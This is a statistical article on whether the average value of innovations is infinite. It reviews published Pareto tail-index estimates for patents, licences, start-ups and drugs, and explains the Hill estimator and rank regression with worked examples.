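# Is the average value of an innovation infinite? Tail index estimates below one and forecasts of algorithmic gains

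## What a Pareto tail index is and why a value of one matters

Innovations differ enormously in value. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, gathered returns on patents, university licences, start-up companies and new drugs. In each of their samples, the most valuable tenth of cases held between 48% and 93% of the total value. When value is this concentrated, it is not obvious that innovations have an average value that data could estimate, or that past innovations indicate how valuable the next one may be.

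Both questions depend largely on the tail index α, which measures how quickly values become rarer as they get larger. The average is finite if α is above one, and the average of a large enough sample will approach it. If α is one or less, the theoretical average is infinite. Several published estimates for innovations are below one.

Value here usually means money, such as royalties, profits or the price of a company. For methods of training AI models, it means the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training) needed for a given performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model that uses the innovation performs as well as one trained without it on five times the compute, the gain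 is 5.

### The Pareto distribution and the lognormal

The survival function of a quantity X gives, for every size x, the probability P(X > x) that X exceeds x. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m it is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m.

The exponent α is the tail index. When x is multiplied by ten, the probability of exceeding it shrinks by a factor of 10^α, whatever the starting value of x, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Among innovations worth more than a million euros, one in a hundred is worth more than ten million if α = 2, one in ten if α = 1, and about one in five if α = 0.7.

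If α = 0.7, an innovation that beats the current record has a 20% chance of beating it at least tenfold, however large the record is, and an even chance of beating it by a factor of 2.7 or more. If α = 2, the chance of a tenfold jump is 1%. Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that power laws are the only distributions that look the same at every scale in this way.

Few real data sets follow a Pareto distribution across their whole range, so most claims concern only a Pareto tail. This means that above some threshold, the survival function P(X > x) falls roughly as x^(−α). Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define this exactly. A variable has a power-law tail with index α if P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where L is a slowly varying function, such as the logarithm, for which L(tx)/L(x) approaches one for every fixed t as x grows. Small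 and middling values can follow any pattern.

The main alternative to the Pareto is the lognormal distribution, in which ln X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It arises, at least approximately, when many independent random factors multiply together, because their logarithms add up. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so a lognormal can be very skewed, with a mean 7.4 times the median at σ = 2 and 90 times the median at σ = 3. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a Pareto survival function is a straight line of slope −α, while a lognormal one bends downwards. It eventually falls faster than any power of x, which keeps the lognormal's mean finite whatever the value of σ.

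### Where the mean diverges

The mean weights each value by its probability density, which for a Pareto distribution is α m^α / x^(α+1). So

E[X] = ∫ x · α m^α x^(−α−1) dx = α m^α ∫ x^(−α) dx, with x running from m to infinity.

For α above one, the integral converges and the mean is α/(α−1) times the minimum, m. That is 2m at α = 2, 4.3m at α = 1.3, 11m at α = 1.1 and 101m at α = 1.01. If the integral is cut off at an upper limit B, it equals m ln(B/m) at α = 1 and grows like B^(1−α) for α below one. Both increase without bound as B does, so the mean is infinite.

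The range of values can be divided into tenfold bands, from m to 10m, from 10m to 100m and so on. Moving up one band makes the values ten times larger and 10^α times rarer, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). At α = 1.3 that factor is about one half, and the contributions add up to a finite total. At α = 1 every band contributes the same amount, about 2.3m, and the mean is infinite because there are infinitely many bands. At α = 0.7 each band contributes about twice as much as the one below it, so the rare, enormous values contribute more to the mean than all the ordinary ones together.

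The St Petersburg game, which Chen and Wang use as an illustration, closely resembles the α = 1 case. A player tosses a fair coin until the first tail and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. Each n has probability 2^(−n), so it adds one dollar to the expected payoff. There are infinitely many possible n, so the expected payoff is infinite, although few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. A simpler example of a variable with an infinite mean is the reciprocal of a number picked uniformly between zero and one. It exceeds x with probability 1/x, which makes it a Pareto variable with α = 1.

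An infinite mean is different from an undefined one. The Cauchy distribution, a standard textbook example of an undefined mean, has a tail of index one on each side of zero. Its positive half contributes plus infinity to the mean and its negative half contributes minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined. A positive variable has no negative half, so its mean always exists, either as a finite number or as infinity. Net profits can be negative, but if an investor can lose no more than the stake, the losses have a finite mean and cannot cancel an infinite mean gain.

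The typical innovation can have a modest value even when the mean is infinite. The median of a Pareto distribution is 2^(1/α) times the minimum, or about 2.7 times at α = 0.7. The infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, since no real innovation could be worth more than the whole economy.

### Three exponents for one tail

Anyone who compares published exponents has to check which exponent each author means. Scherer and colleagues report the tail index. Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is one larger because differentiating x^(−α) lowers the power by one, and he uses the letter α for it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, uses ξ = 1/α, where α is the tail index and not Newman's exponent. ξ is the shape parameter of the generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians fit to the amounts by which observations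 exceed a high threshold.

| Tail index α | Density exponent α + 1 | Extreme-value parameter ξ = 1/α | Mean of a pure Pareto, in multiples of its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.43 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The mean is infinite when the tail index is at most one, which is equivalent to a density exponent of at most two or a ξ of at least one. Confusing these parameters can make a finite mean look infinite, or an infinite one look finite. If ξ = 0.77, the tail index is 1.3 and the mean is 4.3 times the minimum, but a reader who takes 0.77 for the tail index will conclude that the mean is infinite. So will a reader who mistakes the tail index of 1.3 for a density exponent and subtracts one to get 0.3. Newman lists a density exponent of 1.83 for the intensity of solar flares,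 so the tail index is 0.83 and the mean is infinite. A reader who takes 1.83 for the tail index will conclude that the mean is finite. Chen and Wang, who use tail indices throughout, put solar flares at about 0.8.

The letter used for an exponent doesn't show which exponent it is. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, call the tail index μ, which is also the usual symbol for the lognormal's location parameter. The slope of a graph depends on what is plotted on each axis. Scherer and colleagues count the innovations worth at least a given amount and plot the logarithm of that count against the logarithm of value, so their line has slope −α. Sornette and Zajdenweber put value on the vertical axis and rank on the horizontal one, so their line has slope −1/α. The quickest check is to find where an author says the mean becomes infinite. If it is infinite when the exponent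 is at or below two, the exponent is a density exponent.

### What happens to the average of a sample

Every sample has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite, because it contains finitely many finite numbers. Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, the averages of repeated samples vary so widely that one average cannot be used to predict the next one reliably.

For α below one, the average also tends to climb as the sample grows, because the largest observation grows faster than the sample size. Among n observations, the expected number above x is n(m/x)^α. This falls to one at x = m n^(1/α), so the largest observation is typically about that size. With α = 0.7, the largest of 100 innovations is worth roughly 720 times the minimum, and the largest of 1,000 is worth roughly 19,000 times the minimum, about 27 times as much for ten times as many draws.

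In large samples, the observations other than the largest add up, on average, to α/(1−α) times the largest, or 2.3 times at α = 0.7, so the total grows at the same rate as the largest value, n^(1/α). Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou derive the same rule for the typical total by a similar argument in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*. Dividing by n gives an average that grows as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.7 that exponent is 0.43, so the average is about 2.7 times higher with ten times the data and about 7 times higher with a hundred times the data. At α = 0.5 the average grows in proportion to the sample size.

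These figures describe the typical case, and any one data set can differ from them greatly. They follow from the generalised central limit theorem, which *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) restates for positive variables with power-law tails. For α below one, the distribution of the total divided by n^(1/α) approaches a fixed limit and does not keep narrowing as n grows. The average of a growing data set therefore falls slowly through a run of ordinary cases and jumps when a very large one arrives.

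A small sample will thus usually understate what a larger one would show. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) shows that when α is between zero and one, the average of a small sample from a large but finite population typically lies far below the population average. There is no such systematic shift when α is above one. Scherer and colleagues point out that if α is below one, an investor who buys an ever larger portfolio of innovations cannot count on the average return stabilizing. Sornette and Zajdenweber argue that, on a national scale, a few discoveries would determine the whole cumulative return on research, however long the period.

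The difficulty of estimating an average changes gradually as the tail index α crosses one. When α is between one and two, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the sample average converges slowly, with a typical error that shrinks as n^(1/α − 1) for n observations. At α = 1.3, ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 3.2 for a variable with finite variance. At α = 1.1 the factor is 1.2. With a few hundred observations, someone can estimate the average hardly any better when the true tail index is 1.1 than when it is 0.9.

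A lognormal has a finite mean, but its sample average can also keep rising for a while as data are added. Romeo and colleagues gauge how much data is needed using C² = e^(σ²) − 1, the squared ratio of the distribution's standard deviation to its mean. Until the sample is much larger than C², its average typically falls short of the true mean and tends to rise with more data. At σ = 2, C² is about 54, which most data sets on innovation exceed. At σ = 3, it is about 8,100, so the average of a few hundred observations would still be rising.

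## Tail exponents reported for innovations, patents and start-ups

Estimates of the tail index for innovations depend heavily on how value is measured. Published studies have used owners' valuations of their patents, licence royalties, investors' returns on start-ups, profits from new drugs, and the number of later patents that cite an earlier one. Estimates based on money run from 0.43 to about 1.4, and most are below one, while those based on citations run from about 3 to 5.

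### Patents, licences, start-ups and drugs

The broadest collection of estimates for money comes from Scherer and colleagues, who measured value in four ways:

- For patents, they asked the owners, through a survey and interviews. The sample covers 772 inventions of German origin and 222 of US origin, all from German patent applications of 1977. Every owner had paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep the patent in force until its full term ended in 1995.
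- For university licences, they used royalties. One data set holds Harvard's royalties from 1977 to 1995 on 118 bundles of patents. Another holds the yearly royalties of six research universities from 1991 to 1994, on 350 to 466 bundles.
- For start-ups, they used investors' gains and losses. Two samples, from the firms Venture Economics and Horsley Keogh, cover 1,053 investments by US venture capital firms between 1969 and 1988. A third follows the share prices of high-technology companies from their initial public offerings (IPOs) in 1983 to 1986 up to the end of 1995.
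- For drugs, they used estimates by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon of the discounted profits, before research costs, from 98 drugs introduced in the United States in the 1970s and 66 introduced between 1980 and 1984.

They then fitted a straight line to log rank against log value, once for all observations and once for roughly the most valuable quarter.

| Data set | Observations | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index, all observations | Tail index, right tail | Observations in the tail |
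|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.87 | 81 |
| Patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Six universities' royalties, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.50–0.52 | 0.61–0.65 | 153–233 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 136 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 285 |
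| IPOs, value in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 0.43 | 1.22 | 23 |
| Drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 0.41 | 1.36 | 17 |

Only the drugs have a right-tail index above one. If each year of university royalties counts as a separate sample, ten of the twelve samples have an index below one. That count overstates the evidence, because four of the ten come from the same six universities in successive years, presumably with many of the same licences. The two venture capital estimates, 0.97 and 0.90, are also too close to one for samples of this size to show whether the true value is above or below it.

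The share of the distribution counted as the "right tail" varies between rows. For the German inventions it is the top 10%, because Scherer and colleagues kept only the patents on which they had detailed interviews. Where they had values only in classes, they included the whole class that contained the 25% mark, which is presumably why the tail includes between 44% and 57% of the university licences. The data bend downwards on logarithmic axes, so a fit that includes more low-value observations gives a lower index. A fit to the top 10% of university licences would probably give an index above 0.65.

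The estimate also depends on the date of measurement. Scherer and colleagues tracked 53 of the IPO companies, all of which survived to 1995. For the 13 most valuable at each date, the estimated index fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987, which implies a finite mean, to 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995, which both imply an infinite mean. Their table has 0.82 for 1995, apparently for the same 13 companies, and the article does not explain the difference. A few companies had pulled far ahead of the rest. An investment of $1,000 in Adobe had become $77,565, while the same sum in five companies picked at random had mostly stayed below $2,000.

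Two estimates for drugs conflict despite coming from the same source. Sornette's *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* gives a tail index of about 2/3, from an unpublished fit to Grabowski and Vernon's drugs ranked in tenths. Sornette argues that an earlier analysis of drug profits by Scherer found too thin a tail because it subtracted production and marketing costs from sales. That cannot explain the gap between 2/3 and the 1.22 and 1.36 in the table. Subtracting a fixed cost leaves the far tail unchanged and flattens the plot at lower values, which would make the estimated index too low. The profit figures also came from multiplying sales by a constant margin, which does not change the slope. A likelier reason is that Sornette's fit reaches further down the curve, since Scherer and colleagues get only 0.43 and 0.41 when they fit all the drugs.

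Assuming a constant margin may still have made the tail of profits look thinner than it was. Scherer and colleagues think it plausible that best-selling drugs had higher margins than other drugs. If profits are proportional to sales raised to the power b, the tail index of profits is the tail index of sales divided by b. The estimate for the 1970s drugs would fall from 1.22 to 1 if a drug with ten times the sales made about 17 times the profit.

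### Money and citations

Citation counts are much easier to get than financial data, because patent offices record which earlier patents each new one cites. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated tail indices for both. Their citation data came from the European and US patent offices and a small dataset on CT scanners that Manuel Trajtenberg had compiled. Their financial data came from Harvard's licence revenues and two surveys in which respondents in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom valued their own patented innovations.

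The estimates of α for the citations and the Harvard revenues come from the Hill estimator, which applies maximum likelihood to the observations above a threshold. A statistical rule determined the threshold. The survey answers came in value classes, so their estimates come from a version of maximum likelihood for grouped data, repeated with several definitions of the tail.

The financial data gave tail indices of around 0.6 to 1, and the citations gave 3 to 5. Silverberg and Verspagen's 2004 working version gives "around 0.7" for the financial data. Both figures for the financial data are tail indices, not density exponents. A density that falls as x^(−1) or more slowly has infinite area under its tail, so a published estimate of one or less cannot be a density exponent.

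The Dutch and British surveys provide new evidence for a tail index below one, using a different method from Scherer and colleagues' regressions. The Harvard revenues are less independent evidence because they probably overlap with the licences in the table above.

Patent values have a much heavier tail than patent citations. At the citation tail index of 4, patents with ten times as many citations are 10,000 times rarer, while at the value index of 0.7, patents worth ten times as much are only about five times rarer. An index of 4 gives citations a finite mean and variance, so an analyst who used them as a proxy for monetary value would conclude that the average value of an innovation is finite and stable.

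That conclusion would require monetary value to rise very steeply with citations. If value were proportional to the citation count raised to some power b, the tail index of value would be that of citations divided by b. To match Silverberg and Verspagen's estimates, b would have to be between 3 and about 8, so a patent with ten times the citations would be worth at least a thousand times as much.

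Citations predict value poorly. Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, in *The value of European patents*, compared inventors' valuations with four indicators: citations, references, claims and the number of countries in which the owner applied. In the discussion-paper version, the four together explained only 2.7% of the variance in value, although highly cited patents tended to be more valuable. Most of the variation must come from other things, such as the size of the market or the strength of competitors. If value is the product of citations and an independent factor with a heavier tail, it has the tail index of that other factor. Citation counts can then give only an upper bound on the tail index of value.

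*Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* attributes the distribution of patent citations to two effects, neither of which depends on profit: patents that already have many citations attract more, and patents attract fewer as they age. *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019) points out that citations may also partly capture technological and social value, which can differ from what the patent's owner earns.

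Tail estimates based on royalties or citations do not carry over directly to methods of training AI models, because a compute-equivalent gain is a technical measure and its distribution could have a different tail.

### Patent values from share prices and inventor surveys

Two later sources of data cover many more patents. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, inferred the value of patents granted to US firms between 1926 and 2010 from the stock market's reaction to news about them. The calculation, which *Citations or dollars?* (2021) and *The anatomy of Green AI technologies* (2025) both describe, starts from the firm's share return over the two days after the grant, minus the return on the market. A statistical model splits this excess return R into a part v due to the patent and a part due to unrelated news. The value of the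 patent is then

value = E[v | R] × M / (N × (1 − 0.56)),

where M is the firm's market capitalisation on the day before and N is the number of patents the firm received that day. The 0.56 is the average rate at which the patent office grants applications. Investors already expected a grant with about that probability, so the share price reacts only to the remaining 44% of the patent's value.

These estimates cover more than a million patent families, but there seems to be no published tail index for them, and one would be hard to interpret. The model assumes that v follows a truncated normal distribution, which has a thin tail. It then multiplies by firm size, which has a tail index of about one, as Chen and Wang note. A heavy tail in the estimates could therefore come from the sizes of the firms rather than from their patents. Dividing by N also gives a breakthrough and a worthless patent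 the same value if the firm received both on the same day.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* that the error in these values is negatively correlated with the true value. The method pulls extreme values towards the average, so it tends to undervalue the most valuable patents, which are the ones that determine a tail index.

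The other source is a large European survey of inventors, from which Gambardella and colleagues estimated a mean patent value of more than 3 million euros, a median of about a tenth of that, and a most common value of a few thousand euros. These figures show strong skewness but do not determine a tail index. A pure Pareto distribution whose mean is ten times its median has α of about 1.05, but its most common value would be its minimum, which is about 150,000 euros here rather than a few thousand. A lognormal with σ of about 2.1 matches all three figures and has a finite mean. None of this shows how quickly values become rarer above, say, 100 million euros.

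### Newer data on start-ups

More recent estimates for start-ups range from below one to slightly above it, depending on which investments they include and how old those are. Othman (2020, *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*) analysed 1,808 investments on AngelList, an online platform for investing in young companies. All were at least a year old and had either ended or changed in valuation. Othman fitted a power law to the profitable ones, including those with only paper gains, and found a "shape parameter" of about 2.3.

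This is a density exponent, because Othman puts the boundary for an undefined mean at 2. The tail index is one less, about 1.3, so the mean is finite. Othman's graph supports this reading, as it shows that 1% of the profitable investments returned at least 22 times the stake. A Pareto distribution starting at the break-even point would put 1.8% of them at or above that return with a tail index of 1.3, but only 0.08% with a tail index of 2.3.

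*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) recommends α = 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake as a rough description of several large data sets, and its α is open to the same confusion. If 2.05 were the tail index, the average investment would lose about a third of its value and only one in a thousand would return at least ten times the stake. Venture capital could hardly survive with those returns. If 2.05 is the density exponent, the tail index is 1.05 and about one investment in 34 returns at least ten times the stake.

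The mean is then 7.4 times the stake, which is implausibly high and comes mostly from returns far out in the tail. The paper itself objects that the fitted curve allows unlimited returns, whereas the highest venture capital returns over the previous two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the stake. It also objects that the curve has a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake, whereas most losing investments return nothing.

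*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) had earlier reported a more extreme result for seed investments, the first outside money that a start-up raises. In an interview, Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman described the returns as a power law with an unbounded mean, which implies a tail index of at most one. The pattern appears only once start-ups are a little over five years old. Othman attributes it to start-ups growing fastest in their first years. Seed investors hold their shares through those years and have the longest time for gains to compound.

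The 2019 and 2020 results need not conflict. The 1,808 investments behind the index of 1.3 include some that were only a year old and some from later funding rounds, which have less growth ahead. The index also fell as Scherer and colleagues' IPO companies aged, which fits the same explanation. An exponent for start-ups therefore means little without the age of the investments, and an estimate from young companies will probably be higher than the exponent for final returns. AngelList has a commercial interest here because it earns fees when people invest widely through its platform.

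### What the authors conclude from these exponents

The exponents have led to seemingly contradictory advice for investors. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, warn that no portfolio strategy can remove the substantial variability that remains even with many projects. Sornette and Othman argue that bigger portfolios do better.

Sornette's argument relies on the typical average rising with the number of draws when α is below one. At Sornette's index of 2/3, typical sales per product grow as the square root of the number of products, so merging two equal drug companies would raise typical sales per product by about 41%.

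A merger improves the typical outcome, even though in any given year the merged company sells exactly what the two would have sold separately. The larger company is more likely to own one of the rare blockbusters, and so to cover costs that grow in proportion to its number of products. Sornette offers the result as a benchmark under "somewhat restrictive" assumptions, which ignore any effect of size on how well a company does research. The result also depends on a tail index below one. If the right figures for drugs are 1.22 and 1.36, total sales in large portfolios grow only in proportion to the number of products.

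The two views are compatible when α is below one. A larger portfolio typically earns more per project, but the total it earns is just as unpredictable relative to the usual size of that total, because a few projects still account for most of it.

Othman argues that seed investors should back every credible deal, since adding investments raises the expected return. Strictly, if the mean is infinite, even a single investment has an infinite expected return, and adding more raises the typical return instead. The advice is also hard to follow, since it gives no guidance about future deals. Othman concedes in the interview that "credible" here means seed deals on AngelList that turned out to be winners.

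A milder form of the advice holds even when the mean is finite. In 2020, Othman drew random portfolios of ten from the 1,808 investments, whose tail index was about 1.3. An equal stake in every investment beat 66% of these portfolios before fees. In artificial data drawn from the fitted power law, it beat 73%. Whether α is above or below 1, a portfolio of ten usually misses the few investments that make up much of the total return.

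Scherer and Harhoff conclude fairly firmly that evaluators should not judge a public technology programme a failure because many of its projects fail, and should look instead at its few big successes. They also conclude that a programme often has to support a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a big success. These recommendations rest only on the large share of value held by the top tenth of cases, so they would still hold if the tail index were somewhat above one or if the distribution were lognormal.

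The same researchers doubt that these values follow a Pareto distribution. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that royalties, drug profits and start-up returns were closer to a lognormal. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found the same for the German patents. Scherer and colleagues say that averages fail to stabilize as portfolios grow, but only in "the pure Pareto case".

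Sornette and Zajdenweber conclude that any assessment of the economic benefits of research over a limited period is highly unreliable, which is a stronger claim than the others here, though it rests on weaker data. They estimated their exponent from the film industry because its revenues are public and because they see films, like research, as uncertain investments that depend on talent and luck. For the 100 highest-earning films of 1993, which ranged from *Jurassic Park* at $868 million down to about $23 million, they estimated a tail index of 1.3 ± 0.1. Their estimate across 1977 to 1994 was about 1.5. Both values imply an infinite variance but a finite mean. They suspect that the index for research is lower, because a discovery such as electricity or antibiotics keeps producing benefits for so long, but they have no measurements to confirm this.

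Silverberg and Verspagen see consequences for both growth theory and policy. Growth models often treat innovation as a stream of many small, independent improvements whose randomness averages out across the economy, which would not happen if the mean were infinite. They write cautiously that the variance, and "possibly even" the mean, may not exist.

Sornette also became more cautious later. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (Sornette, 2007) repeats the index of 2/3 for drugs but adds that Harhoff and Scherer had strongly rejected a power law for a full sample of about 800 valuable patents. Sornette calls it "a delicate statistical problem" to determine whether the extreme tail of returns from innovation follows a power law with a small exponent.

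## How to estimate the exponent and its margin of error

Estimating a tail index takes five steps:

1. Sort the values from largest to smallest and plot the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of value.
2. Choose a threshold above which the points lie close to a straight line.
3. Estimate α from the observations above the threshold.
4. Compute the margin of error, which depends mainly on k, the number of observations above the threshold.
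5. Move the threshold up and down to see whether the estimate changes.

### Plotting the data and choosing a threshold

The largest value has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A value's rank is the number of observations at least as large, so rank divided by sample size estimates the survival function. On a plot of log rank against log value, a Pareto tail appears as a straight line of slope −α.

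The top few points are weak evidence of whether the plot is straight, because they scatter so much. In a Pareto tail, the natural logarithm of the largest value has a standard deviation of about 1.28/α. At α = 0.7, the largest value can easily be a factor of six above or below the line. Scherer and colleagues' plot of German patents has one such point, a patent worth about a billion marks, and the rest of the plot bends downwards.

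Because of this bend, a line through all 772 German patents has a slope of 0.42, while a line through the top 81 has a slope of 0.87. The 0.42 averages over a flat stretch of low values and a steeper stretch of high ones. Only the steep stretch bears on whether the mean is finite, so 0.42 is not a tail index. With an index of 0.42, a tenth of the patents above the threshold would be worth at least 240 times the threshold, compared with 14 times for an index of 0.87. A large sample doesn't fix this. The standard formula for 772 observations gives a narrow 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.46, but that interval is for the slope across all the patents, not for the tail index.

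The plot can bend even when the underlying values have a Pareto tail. Scherer and colleagues simulated 200 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5. They then raised or lowered each value by a random fraction of its neighbours' values, as might happen with related patents, and the plot became concave.

A threshold that is too low biases the estimate, as *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) explains, and one that is too high leaves few observations. *Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution* (Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni, 2014) shows how large the bias can be, using simulated samples of 2,000 values with a tail index of exactly 1 but a steeper decline at low values. In the most distorted case, the average Hill estimate was 1.18 from the top 50 values and 1.48 from the top 500. Innovation data usually decline less steeply at low values than in the tail, so a low threshold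 makes the estimate of α too small and a false finding of an infinite mean more likely.

A Hill plot helps the analyst choose k. It shows the Hill estimate for each possible k, and the analyst looks for a range over which the estimate barely changes. Chen and Wang reproduce a plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the estimate is stable at about 0.85 with a threshold near the top 5% of the sample. Some plots have no stable range, such as one for AT&T's shares that Chen and Wang mention.

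Chen and Wang also give a rule of thumb of using the top 1% to 5% of the sample. This suits data sets with thousands of observations, but it would leave only 8 to 39 of the German patents and one to six of Harvard's 118 licences. Scherer and colleagues used much broader tails, from 10% to 57% of the observations.

Software can also choose the threshold. One method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* fits α at each candidate threshold, measures the distance between the fitted curve and the data, and keeps the threshold with the smallest distance. This stops an analyst from picking a threshold to get a preferred answer. The usual error formulas treat the threshold as known, so they leave out uncertainty about where the tail begins. To include it, an analyst can resample the data many times and choose the threshold again each time.

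### The Hill estimator

Above a threshold u, a Pareto tail has the density αu^α/x^(α+1). For k observations above u, the log-likelihood is, apart from terms that do not involve α,

k ln α − α Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

It is highest where its derivative, k/α − Σ ln(xᵢ/u), equals zero. This gives the Hill estimator:

α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

In words, α̂ is the reciprocal of the average logarithm of value over threshold.

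A sample might have ten values above a threshold of 1: 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3, 4, 7, 15 and 80. Their natural logarithms are 0.10, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59, 0.79, 1.10, 1.39, 1.95, 2.71 and 4.38, which add up to 13.66. So α̂ = 10/13.66 = 0.73, which implies an infinite mean.

The largest value contributes almost a third of that sum. Without it, the estimate would be 9/9.28 = 0.97. An error in its size matters less because the estimator uses logarithms. If the 80 were really 800, the estimate would be 0.63. Omitting the largest values is therefore a bigger problem than measuring them roughly.

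The margin of error follows from a property of the Pareto distribution. The logarithm ln(x/u) has an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation both equal 1/α. The average of k such logarithms has a relative error of 1/√k, and so, approximately, does α̂. Its standard error is

α̂/√k.

For the ten values, the standard error is 0.23, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from 0.28 to 1.19. Ten observations are too few to establish whether the mean is finite, even with an estimate as low as 0.73.

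Samples this small call for an exact interval and a bias correction. The exact interval, which uses the chi-squared distribution, runs from 0.35 to 1.25. The estimator is too high on average by a factor of k/(k − 1), and correcting for this lowers the estimate from 0.73 to 0.66.

Published formulas differ slightly, because many take the smallest tail observation as the threshold. That observation then adds nothing to the sum, so the numerator should be k − 1. With 1.1 as the threshold, the ten values give an exponent of 0.71 with a numerator of 9 and 0.79 with a numerator of 10. Chen and Wang use k and mention the k − 1 version, while Bottazzi and colleagues use k − 1. The difference is negligible with a few hundred observations.

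The last step is to vary the threshold. Raising it from 1.1 to 4 leaves three values above it and lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.62. The change is small, but with three values the standard error is about 0.36, so only a very large change would have been informative.

The Hill estimator returns a positive number even when the data have no power-law tail. Fedotenkov (2014) warns in *A note on the bootstrap method for testing the existence of finite moments* that the estimator is misleading for thin-tailed distributions.

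### Rank regression

Rank regression fits a least-squares line to the plot of log rank against log value, and takes the slope without its minus sign as α. It is simple, but it gives too low a value in small samples. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, show that the relative bias is about −(ln k)²/(4k), or 8% at k = 50 and 5% at k = 100. Subtracting one half from each rank removes most of it:

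ln(rank − 1/2) = a − α ln(value).

The correction works because the logarithm of the Pareto value at rank t falls, on average, linearly with the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1). Apart from a constant, ln(t − 1/2) is closer to that sum than ln t is, especially for the first few ranks. For the ten values above, the uncorrected slope is 0.55 and the corrected slope is 0.69.

The standard error is

α̂√(2/k),

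which is about 1.4 times that of the Hill estimator. Regression software prints a much smaller number, because it assumes that the points scatter independently around the line. They don't, since each rank counts all the larger values and neighbouring points therefore deviate together. In Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations with k = 50 and α = 1, the average printed error was 0.024, while the estimates actually had a standard deviation of 0.185. For the ten values, the corrected line fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. Software would give a standard error of 0.01, when the right one is 0.31.

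A very small error on a published exponent may therefore need recalculating. Sornette and Zajdenweber estimated an exponent of 1.3 ± 0.1 for the top 100 films of 1993. If they took it from the slope of their rank plot, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval is 0.94 to 1.66. That interval includes one, so the estimate doesn't rule out an infinite mean, although the published error of 0.1 makes it appear to.

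Bottazzi and colleagues recommend the Hill estimator whenever individual values are available. With 500 observations and a true index of 1.1, a test based on the Hill estimator correctly rejected an index of 1 about 70% of the time, compared with 15–20% for rank regression with or without the correction.

Rank regression is somewhat less sensitive to a threshold that is slightly too low. In the simulation with the distorted tail, tests using the top 50 values falsely rejected α = 1 in 28% of samples with the Hill estimator and 5% with corrected rank regression. With the top 500 values, both methods failed almost every time.

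Both estimates are worth computing. Their correlation in the simulations was about 0.7, which implies that they typically differ by about α/√k on a true Pareto tail. A much larger gap suggests that the tail is curved. Bottazzi and colleagues cite a study by Gabaix and Landier of the 500 most valuable US listed firms, in which the Hill estimate averaged 1.09 from 1978 to 2004 and the rank estimate 0.87. The expected gap for 500 firms is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An analyst who used only one method would have reported a finite mean with the Hill estimate or an infinite mean with the rank estimate.

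Fitting a line to a plot of frequencies is far less accurate than fitting one to a plot of ranks. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) compares methods on simulated data. Maximum likelihood gave an average density exponent of 2.50, or a tail index of 1.50. The line through the frequencies gave an average tail index of 0.60, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean.

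### Shifted values and values in classes

The Hill estimator is sensitive to adding a constant to every value. Suppose the ten values above were royalties and each licence also earned a fixed fee of 1. The values become 2.1, 2.3 and so on up to 81, and the threshold becomes 2. The Hill estimate rises from 0.73 to 1.00, although a fixed fee cannot change the index of the far tail.

The generalised Pareto distribution avoids this problem because it describes only the excess over the threshold, y = x − u, which stays the same when both x and u shift. Its survival function is

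P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and α = 1/ξ. Maximum likelihood, which here needs a computer, gives ξ = 1.30 for the ten values, with or without the fee, and so α = 0.77.

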